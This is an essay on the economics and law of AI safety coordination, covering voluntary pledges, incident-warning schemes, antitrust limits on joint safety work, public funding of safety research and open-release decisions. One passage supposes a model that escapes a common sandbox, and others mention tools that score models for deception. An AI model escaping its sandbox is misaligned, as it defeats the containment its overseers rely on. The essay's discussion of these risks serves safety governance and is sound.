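Even a pledge without penalties gives critics something to hold a company to. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) makes this case for the Dumfries House Principles, which critics could later quote back at the companies. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers used an earlier pledge this way when they accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise, as TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March but published fuller details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The lawmakers could make the accusation only because the Seoul text was specific enough to break. It would be much harder to accuse a company of breaching a principle that AI should serve people and the environment.

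Pledges can also give lawmakers something to copy. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, much as many had promised to do in Seoul. The state might have passed the law anyway, but the duty was easier to define and cheaper to meet once a dozen companies had written such documents. The text of the Joint Commitment likewise allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the commitment a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open.

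However, a pledge could let politicians say they have dealt with a problem. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks to Americans. If he is right, a pledge that postpones those measures by two years does harm even if every company keeps it.

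There isn't yet much evidence that the Joint Commitment has displaced legislation. Congress was already deadlocked, so no law was about to pass, and calls for one have continued. In December Bill Gates urged Congress to set up a dedicated AI regulator. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027. This kind of pledge is more likely to displace legislation if companies start citing their pledges as a reason to vote down a particular bill. Organisers can guard against this by giving a pledge an expiry date and asking signatories to promise in its text to support a law with the same duties.

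### A test for a pledge

A pledge is more likely to hold when the duty is specific, outsiders can see whether the company complies, and the company would lose something by breaking it.

A duty is specific enough if two people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether a company had met it. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" meets this test, but a company could comply without being audited. A better duty would require the auditor to examine every frontier model, including those the company uses only internally, and to report by a fixed date.

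Outsiders can see whether a company has complied only if someone other than the company publishes the audit results. The auditor could release its name, the questions it examined and its main conclusions, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the company restricted the auditor's access, the auditor should be free to report that too.

As with a safety standard, a company has to expect to lose more by breaking an ethics commitment than it would save, even allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Embarrassment may be enough for a company whose customers care about safety. For other companies, each signatory could leave a deposit with an independent body, which would keep the money if the signatory missed a deadline. Business customers could also write the commitment into their contracts, so that they could leave without penalty if the company broke it.

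None of the three pledges from late 2026 passes the cost test. The Joint Commitment partly passes the other two tests, and anyone can begin checking it on 31 December by asking each of the six companies to name its auditor.

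## How competitors can share warnings without breaking competition law

A company that has had a close call often knows something its rivals could use. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model can escape from a common type of sandbox. Other developers using the same sandbox would want to know at once. But the first developer has already fixed its own copy, so it gains nothing from warning them, and it could lose customers or be sued if it does.

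In a simple example, five developers each find one such flaw a year. A warning is worth 3 points to each of the other four, but its sender loses 6 to embarrassment and legal risk. All five therefore keep quiet, even though each warning would leave the group 6 points better off overall. If they all shared, each would gain 12 points a year from the others' warnings and lose 6 from its own, for a net gain of 6.

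If a trusted intermediary removes the sender's name, the sender's loss from sharing a warning might fall to 1, mostly in staff time. Because that is still a loss, the sender needs some other reason to take part. The group can provide one by passing warnings only to members that send their own, but it can't distinguish a member with nothing to report from one that is hiding something.

Suppose the group imposes a two-year expulsion on any member it catches hiding a flaw. When a warning costs 6, hiding a flaw saves 6, and expulsion costs 12 because the member loses a net gain of 6 a year. Members will hide flaws unless they have more than a 50% chance of getting caught. When a warning costs 1, hiding a flaw saves only 1 and expulsion costs 22, or 11 a year, so a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to deter them. A legal duty to report works similarly, with a fine instead of expulsion.

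| Chance of getting caught that deters hiding | Warnings carry the sender's name | An intermediary removes the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-year expulsion** | 50% | 5% |
| **Fine of 30** | 20% | 3% |

### How aviation does it

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

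The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report near misses, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish anyone, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details, sends out alerts and keeps a searchable public database.

Pilots have something to gain from filing these reports. The FAA doesn't use the reports as evidence, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within 10 days and has had a clean record for the past five years.

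The AI industry could copy this split, with compulsory reports for serious incidents and a confidential scheme for near misses. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the description of a flaw may reveal whose model had it. An intermediary could publish how to defend against the flaw without describing what happened. It could also take reports from individual engineers, as NASA does from pilots and mechanics.

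### Who reports to whom

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the nearest thing frontier developers have to such a scheme. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to break into models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane in Just Security, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

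State laws also require developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report. Fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

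These laws mainly inform governments. California keeps the reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. This confidentiality encourages companies to be candid, but a rival with the same faulty sandbox needs to hear about the fault within days. The state could pass the technical details to an intermediary without naming the company. The law also doesn't cover many near misses, because some of its incident categories require a death or an injury.

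A $1 million fine is small for a frontier developer. If reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost business, the fine alone wouldn't stop it from hiding the incident, even if the state were certain to find out. SB 53's whistleblower protections may matter more, because the scandal of an exposed cover-up could cost the company far more than the fine.

### Keeping quiet until the fix is ready

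Some warnings help attackers if they become public before a fix. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately, and everyone who knows stays silent until a fix is available. This silence is a weakest-link good, because a single leak ends it.

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But news of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

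The damage was smaller than people had feared, at least at first. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Suppose 30 organisations know about a flaw and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it on any given day. The chance of a leak within two weeks is 57%. It falls to 16% if a fix is ready in three days, and to about the same level if only six organisations know for the full two weeks. Short reporting deadlines can make secrecy harder, because every official who receives a report is another person who could leak the flaw. Reports to governments should therefore leave out the details of how to exploit a flaw until a fix exists.

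### What rivals may agree on

Competitors that exchange warnings also have to consider competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so company lawyers have reason to be cautious even when the government is friendly.

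Lawyers call an agreement "naked" if it restrains competition without being part of a useful joint project. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) thinks a private, naked agreement to restrain AI innovation is unlikely to work. Federal courts haven't generally supported such agreements, although a grave enough threat might change that. Hovenkamp also doubts that companies would choose the right amount of restraint, because they would choose the most profitable amount. One discouraging precedent is the government lawsuit, settled in 1969, that accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment.

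Courts treat genuine standard-setting much more leniently. To win, a challenger must show that the group has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. A body that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so the dispute is mostly about whether the standard limits competition. In the leading case, *Eliason*, a maker of commercial refrigerators sued after the National Sanitation Foundation rejected its design. The court upheld the foundation's standards, which gave manufacturers reasonable requirements in advance and states criteria for their own safety rules.

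According to Hovenkamp, competitors who belong to a body that assesses product safety may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. So a rule against releasing any model that fails a published test for help with biological weapons might well survive a legal challenge, even though it would delay some releases. An agreement not to train a larger model before March would be much harder to defend, because it would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones.

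### When members abuse a standard

In *Allied Tube* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires, in its electrical code. Makers of rival steel conduit packed the association's annual meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal, and it lost by 394 votes to 390.

The steel side argued that many governments adopt the code as law, so influencing the association was lobbying, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to rivals who had rigged a private body's vote. The association later reversed its decision, and Hovenkamp notes that builders now use plastic conduit widely.

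In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices also sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped write an enquiry to the committee and shape its reply, which wrongly implied that a competitor's device was unsafe. His company's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying that device. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing, because its officials had appeared to speak for it.

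Companies that sell closed AI models could vote in a standards body for a safety test that open-weight models can't pass, whether or not the test measures danger. The body can protect itself by limiting each company's votes, keeping people out of decisions about their competitors, publishing its reasons and hearing appeals.

### The request for an exemption

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But doubt about what the law allows can be enough to deter a company from cooperating, as a March 2026 article in Lawfare points out. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a case where antitrust concerns may have limited the work, though companies also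 have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models.

The evidence is stronger for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that foreign developers had once been 12 to 18 months behind American ones, and that distillation had helped cut the gap to 4 to 6 months. According to Schnabel and Crane, he also said that members had talked cautiously about identifying distillation but had not discussed countering it, because of antitrust concerns.

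In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for one. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the essay and the rival leaders' public replies as an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Public statements of support seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, but companies have to spend money defending themselves even against a weak case.

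Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". The regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

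### The Banks–Schiff bill

U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July that would create an exemption. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. But the text of the bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, serious disruption to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these.

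Companies could share information about these risks and help each other address them. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing which risk they were addressing and how. In either case, reducing the risk would have to be essentially their only purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for anything else.

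If a company were sued, it would have to prove it met these conditions, so the bill wouldn't remove the cost of defending a case. The government could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

The safeguards on joint delays look weak. Companies would have to notify the department but wouldn't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why a model was late. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing and dividing up markets only in the part on sharing information, although the requirement of a single purpose should rule them out for delays too.

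The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before later negotiations. Congress was still working on that bill in early December, so companies couldn't yet rely on an exemption.

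### A new law or better guidance?

Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop the proposal, argue that companies need to act faster than the existing procedures allow. The Justice Department and the FTC can review a planned collaboration in advance, but the review often takes months. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*.

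Some precautions fail unless several companies take them. If one developer limits a powerful model to trusted customers, a foreign laboratory can distil a similar model from a competitor's. A developer might be willing to give the government 90 days to test a model before release instead of the voluntary 30, but not if its rivals would launch first. In both cases the developers would need to coordinate, and Schnabel and Crane think antitrust fears would probably stop them.

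Cybersecurity may offer a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an explicit exemption the next year. That law may still protect companies that share warnings about ordinary attempts to break in and steal a model, but its protections are due to expire on 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035.

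In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. They propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government offers real leadership.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought guidance would be easier to correct than a law if the technology changed.

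A third objection concerned the rule of reason. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts or agencies could weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety after a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. If the expert is right, a joint slowdown might be illegal even if it made people safer.

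Guidance would probably be enough for many exchanges of technical warnings, which existing law already seems to allow. But it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers who sued in September. It would help even less with joint delays, since an agency can't promise that a court will accept them. Congress could protect warnings now and allow joint delays only with the Justice Department's approval, for a fixed period and with a public explanation. This would address many of the critics' concerns without leaving engineers afraid to warn their counterparts about a flaw.

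### From safest to riskiest

The list gives a rough order of antitrust risk for American companies without an exemption.

1. Making reports that the law requires, or asking a government for new rules. Competitors may generally lobby together.
2. Publishing safety findings for everyone at once, without prices or launch plans.
3. Delaying a model without consulting rivals. A public offer to slow down if they do is riskier, as the September lawsuit shows.
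4. Sending competitors the technical details of a flaw or an attack, preferably through an intermediary. Each company should then decide for itself what to do.
5. Testing one another's models. Unreleased models carry more risk because they reveal commercial plans, so an independent tester could examine them and pass on only the safety results.
6. Writing a safety standard through an open process that gives competitors a fair hearing.
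7. Agreeing not to deploy models that fail the standard, or jointly refusing to serve a customer suspected of distillation. The refusal could look like an illegal boycott, so it is safer to share the evidence and let each company choose.
8. Delaying releases together because of a specific danger. A government request may help to explain the delay, but it doesn't by itself make the agreement legal.
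9. Agreeing to slow AI development in general. An article in Lawfare in June 2026 warned that antitrust law might prevent even a pause that each company could verify.
10. Using safety meetings to fix prices or divide up customers. This is a crime, and executives can go to prison for it.

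## How to pay for safety research that everyone can use

Passing on a warning takes little work, because the developer already knows what went wrong. Discovering a new way to make AI safer can take a team of researchers years, and once they publish it, their employer's rivals can use it for free.

Some safety work largely pays for itself. A developer that stops its coding agent from deleting customers' files, for example, will keep more customers. But a published method for detecting when a model is lying helps every developer with a similar model. A shared test for dangerous abilities also helps governments, and basic research into how neural networks store information may help people who haven't entered the field yet. A company that pays for work like this gets only a small part of the benefit, so it will stop paying long before the research stops being worthwhile.

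Paul Samuelson, who defined public goods in 1954, also worked out how much of one is worth buying. Someone buying a private good compares its price with their own benefit. Many developers can use the same finding, however, so their benefits add up. A group should keep spending on a public good until

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ = *c*,

where each *b* is one member's benefit from a little more of the good, and *c* is the cost of providing it.

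Suppose five developers would all use the same research, and each values an extra dollar of it at $20 million divided by the total already spent. Once the total reaches $20 million, another dollar is worth only $1 to each developer, so none of them will pay for more on its own. But that dollar is worth $5 to the five together, and more research is worth its cost to them until the total reaches $100 million. If the public gains four times as much as all the developers combined, the best total for society is $500 million, five times what the developers would spend even if they cooperated perfectly.

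### Is AI safety a public good?

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other organisations, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues conclude that parts of AI safety, but not all of it, are public goods. If the world avoids an AI catastrophe, every country benefits, and one country's safety doesn't use up another's. Safety knowledge also tends to spread, although trade secrets can delay it. But the chips, money and skilled people needed to produce that knowledge are private goods, since an engineer who works for one laboratory isn't available to another. Anyone who asks for public money for AI safety should therefore say which part they mean.

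The report also draws lessons from other fields. Nuclear safety began with national rules, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements in the United States before it influenced international standards. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that AI safety could develop the same way. This would be quicker than waiting for a global agreement, though national rules offer little protection against a dangerous model from abroad. In global health, an outbreak anywhere can spread, so countries need to watch for disease everywhere. In climate negotiations, poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their growth, and countries that use AI but don't build it may fear the same of safety requirements.

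Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could blur who is accountable for it. People now expect the leading developers and states to act, and a duty shared by everyone is easy to neglect. Companies might also invest less if others expected them to give away their results. The loss of accountability seems avoidable if paying for research stays separate from responsibility for a product. A country can tax every driver to fund research on car crashes and still hold a drunk driver responsible for causing one.

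### What people spend now

Current spending is hard to total because the available figures cover different things. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 guide to philanthropic funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest, gave $400 million in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. The estimates for all the funders it lists add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

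These totals include much more than research. Coefficient Giving pays for training courses and career changes, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Many of the numbers are guesses from public information. The forecast for one large funder doubles what it gave in the first half of the year. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one funder passes it to another.

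*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on a hand-collected table of events, gives government funding figures of $159 million for Britain's AISI, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada, and about $20 million each for Australia and the US National Science Foundation. The total of about $309 million is cumulative up to mid-2026, not a yearly budget, and some of it pays for running institutes.

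The history's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful, because the bulletin's estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone is larger than the history's total for those five government bodies over all years. The history counts only grants that its author could itemise, so it misses much of what private donors give.

Company spending is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic measured how it divided its own for one week in July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), but warned that safety research's share doesn't show the total effort, because such research usually needs less computing power than frontier training. Even an exact figure in dollars would combine research that others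 can use with work on the company's own products.

### Shared funds and free tools

UK AISI's Alignment Project is a working example of joint funding. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the British, Canadian and Australian governments among its backers, as well as charities and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first round supported about 60 projects with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get advice from AISI's staff and access to computing power.

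OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and beneficial on its own. So developers don't always free-ride, at least when a contribution is small compared with their budgets and brings good publicity. A government that goes first may also make it easier for others to join, because it has already paid for staff to choose and supervise the projects.

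The fund doesn't provide steady support, however. In February the government said there would be a second round, but AISI later said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers can't easily hire people for a five-year project on that basis.

A single donor can fund safety research without persuading others to contribute. Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member values a good enough to provide it alone. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment. This is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round, and the donor's chief executive called it their biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from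 Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of it depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. But the choice of research then depends heavily on one donor's judgement, and the money stops if that donor loses interest.

Governments and companies also give away testing tools. AISI's Inspect, the testing framework described earlier, saves each developer from writing the same basic software. Anthropic built on it to make Petri, which it released for free in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model plays a user talking to the model under test in invented situations, and another model scores the conversation for signs of deception or other worrying behaviour.

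A company loses little by releasing a tool like this, because it has already paid to build it and outsiders may improve it. When OpenAI released its Evals software in 2023, it also offered early access to GPT-4 to people who contributed good tests, giving them a private reward for adding to a public good. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service to study the safety of open-weight models. The company releases such models itself, so it stands to gain both from the results and from more people learning to use its service.

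Maintenance is harder to fund than a launch. Tests become too easy as models improve, and software needs repairs when the programs it depends on change. A company that releases a tool gets most of the publicity on the first day, which may help explain why even a widely used collection of tests like Inspect Evals had to ask donors for $50,000. Funders could set aside part of each grant for several years of upkeep.

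### Raising the money

General taxation suits research that mainly benefits the public, but it can displace private money. Suppose a government spends $80 million on the research in the five-developer example. Another dollar would then be worth only 25 cents to each developer, so the developers would stop paying their own $20 million. Total spending would be $80 million instead of $100 million. Real developers might not stop paying entirely, and a government can reduce the displacement by funding topics that companies neglect.

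A matching grant funds more research with the same public money. If the government adds $4 to every dollar the developers contribute, each of their dollars buys $5 of research. They will keep contributing until they have given $20 million, and the government will add $80 million, for a total of $100 million. The match works much like the payment of 2 in the earlier five-developer example. The program needs an independent fund or an auditor, because otherwise a company could claim the match for ordinary product work.

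A levy on developers can raise the full $100 million without taxpayers' money. Each developer pays $20 million instead of its $4 million share of the original $20 million, but gets $32 million more in benefits, so it ends up about $16 million ahead. The levy has to be compulsory, like the one in the earlier example. It could also be set as a share of revenue. If developers together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.5% levy would raise $500 million, almost as much as the philanthropic total for 2025.

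Some proposals would have developers contribute computing power instead of money. One from the AI Futures Project, cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), would require a minimum share of computing power to go to transparent safety research. Gan models whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the main example, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. Also taking some from capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

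The percentages depend heavily on how well safety research works, which nobody knows. The model also has only one developer, so it can't show whether several would free-ride on one another. But it suggests that a safety requirement could be useful without slowing capabilities research, if customers can put up with less service.

Voluntary shares are easy to abandon. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, as *A Genealogy of AI Safety* recounts. A legal minimum would be harder to drop. But some important research needs good ideas and skilled people more than chips, so the law should probably let developers pay part of their share in cash.

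Conditional pledges, which work like the refund guarantee described earlier, don't need a government. Suppose each of the five developers promises to pay $20 million if the pledges reach $100 million. Once four have signed, the organisers will be tempted to go ahead with $80 million. The fifth would then get most of the benefit for free, and paying its own $20 million would increase its benefit by only about $4.5 million. Pledges therefore work best for projects that would be useless below a certain size, such as a secure testing centre.

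The economist Alex Tabarrok suggested that, if the total isn't reached, everyone who signed should get a small bonus. The bonus gives a developer that expects the plan to fail a reason to sign, which makes the plan more likely to succeed.

Prizes suit best-shot goods, where a single success is enough. The earlier advice to choose one provider and share the bill assumed that the provider would succeed. Suppose everyone needs a reliable way to check what a data centre is training, worth $50 million in total. Each team that tries to invent one spends $4 million and has a 20% chance of success. A fifth team raises the overall chance of success by about 8 percentage points, which is worth $4.1 million. A sixth adds less than the $4 million it spends. The best number is therefore five, which gives a 67% chance that at least one succeeds.

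A prize of $30 million would attract five teams if they all judged the odds correctly and each successful team had an equal chance of winning. A prize of $50 million, the full value of the invention, would attract 11, and most of the extra work would be wasted. Teams competing for a prize also have to pay their costs in advance, which excludes many academics, and they may hide partial results from their competitors. The judges need a test of success that entrants can't cheat. When researchers still disagree about what success would mean, grants to several teams with different approaches are a better choice.

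| Method | When efforts add up | When one success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **General tax** | Suits work that mainly benefits the public, but may displace private money | Can pay for several teams with different approaches |
| **Levy on developers** | Works well, because no developer can opt out | Can fund a prize or grants |
| **Matching grant** | Works well if auditors can recognise genuine contributions | Less suitable, because it rewards spending rather than success |
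| **Conditional pledge** | Suits projects that need a fixed minimum | Can fund a prize or one chosen team |
| **Prize** | Less suitable, because useful small contributions may win nothing | Works well if judges can recognise success |

### What rival states can share

Most of these methods need an authority that can collect or enforce payment, and no authority has that power over both the United States and China. The two countries can still agree on what is worth studying. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. The contributors included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, though all of them spoke for themselves and not their employers.

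*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring them after release. It also describes "areas of mutual interest", where a developer gains by sharing its results even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. For AI, Song and colleagues suggest that these areas could include carefully defined risk thresholds, some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

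Ben Bucknall and others asked whether research with a geopolitical rival would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm. They found that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects for joint research. Verification is especially useful because rivals have to trust its results before they can agree to anything more ambitious. A detailed test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons is riskier to share, since someone may learn from the questions what to look for. States could agree on what result would count as dangerous and keep the questions secret.

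A state may be happy to share findings and still hope that another state will pay for the research. The Singapore document doesn't solve this, because it sets priorities without committing anyone to fund them. Each country could choose some of the topics, pay its own researchers and publish what they find. No money would have to cross a border, and each government could see whether others were doing their share.

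### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some critics object that safety research can speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard across the industry.

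Blomquist and colleagues think it is fairly easy to separate capabilities from some safety work, such as tools that detect harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and ways to shut a system down. Other safety work is harder to separate. Making a model more reliable also makes it more useful, and methods for supervising very capable models may improve their general abilities. Developers can exploit this ambiguity by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety research.

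Safety research can also improve capabilities, but this effect may be small compared with existing capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research gets 16 times as much computing power as other research, including safety. Even if half of that other research also improved capabilities, it would add only about 3% to the effort already going into them. But computing power is an imperfect guide, because one good idea can matter more than a lot of routine work.

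A funder can also ask whether a company would pay for the research anyway. If a method makes products much better, companies have a reason to develop it themselves, and shared money adds little. If it mainly reveals dangers or helps outsiders check a model, companies are less likely to fund it, and it will probably do less to speed up capabilities. Some research, though, such as research into the internal workings of models, may be underfunded and could still help developers build stronger models. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such research is worth funding if it raises the safety threshold by more than it raises capabilities, but nobody can measure either effect well in advance.

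Any rule that gives companies credit for safety research also has to define it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they design a limit on the computing power used for capabilities research. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid the limit. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI, and they would largely ignore projects that use little computing power.

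The same approach could work for a levy that companies pay partly through their own research. A company would get credit only for work on an agreed list, and an auditor would exclude borderline projects, which companies could still do at their own expense. A small team with an important idea may need salaries but hardly any computing power, so cash grants would suit it better than a required share of computing power.

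## How to decide what research and which models to release openly

When a developer publishes its work, it may give away an advantage, and it may also release something dangerous. Losing the advantage hurts the developer, while the danger falls mostly on other people. A developer can therefore publish too little safe work that would help its competitors and too much dangerous work.

Suppose a developer has records of which training data made its model more honest. Publishing them would save 50 outside research groups $200,000 each, or $10 million in all, but would cost the developer $3 million in lost advantage. The developer keeps them private, even though publication would be worth more than three times its cost. This is the usual problem with public goods, and the methods of paying for safety research can help, such as grants that require publication.

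Suppose five developers have each built a model that criminals could use to attack hospitals. Four keep theirs private, but the fifth misjudges the danger and lets anyone download its model, so criminals can get one despite the other four developers' caution.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone involved wants only what is best for everyone. In their model, each of *N* people can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value, with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

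1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful release safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will release it. With twenty equally careful developers, the chance is 88%. The release goes ahead if the most optimistic developer judges it safe, even if all the others disagree. Similarly, the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

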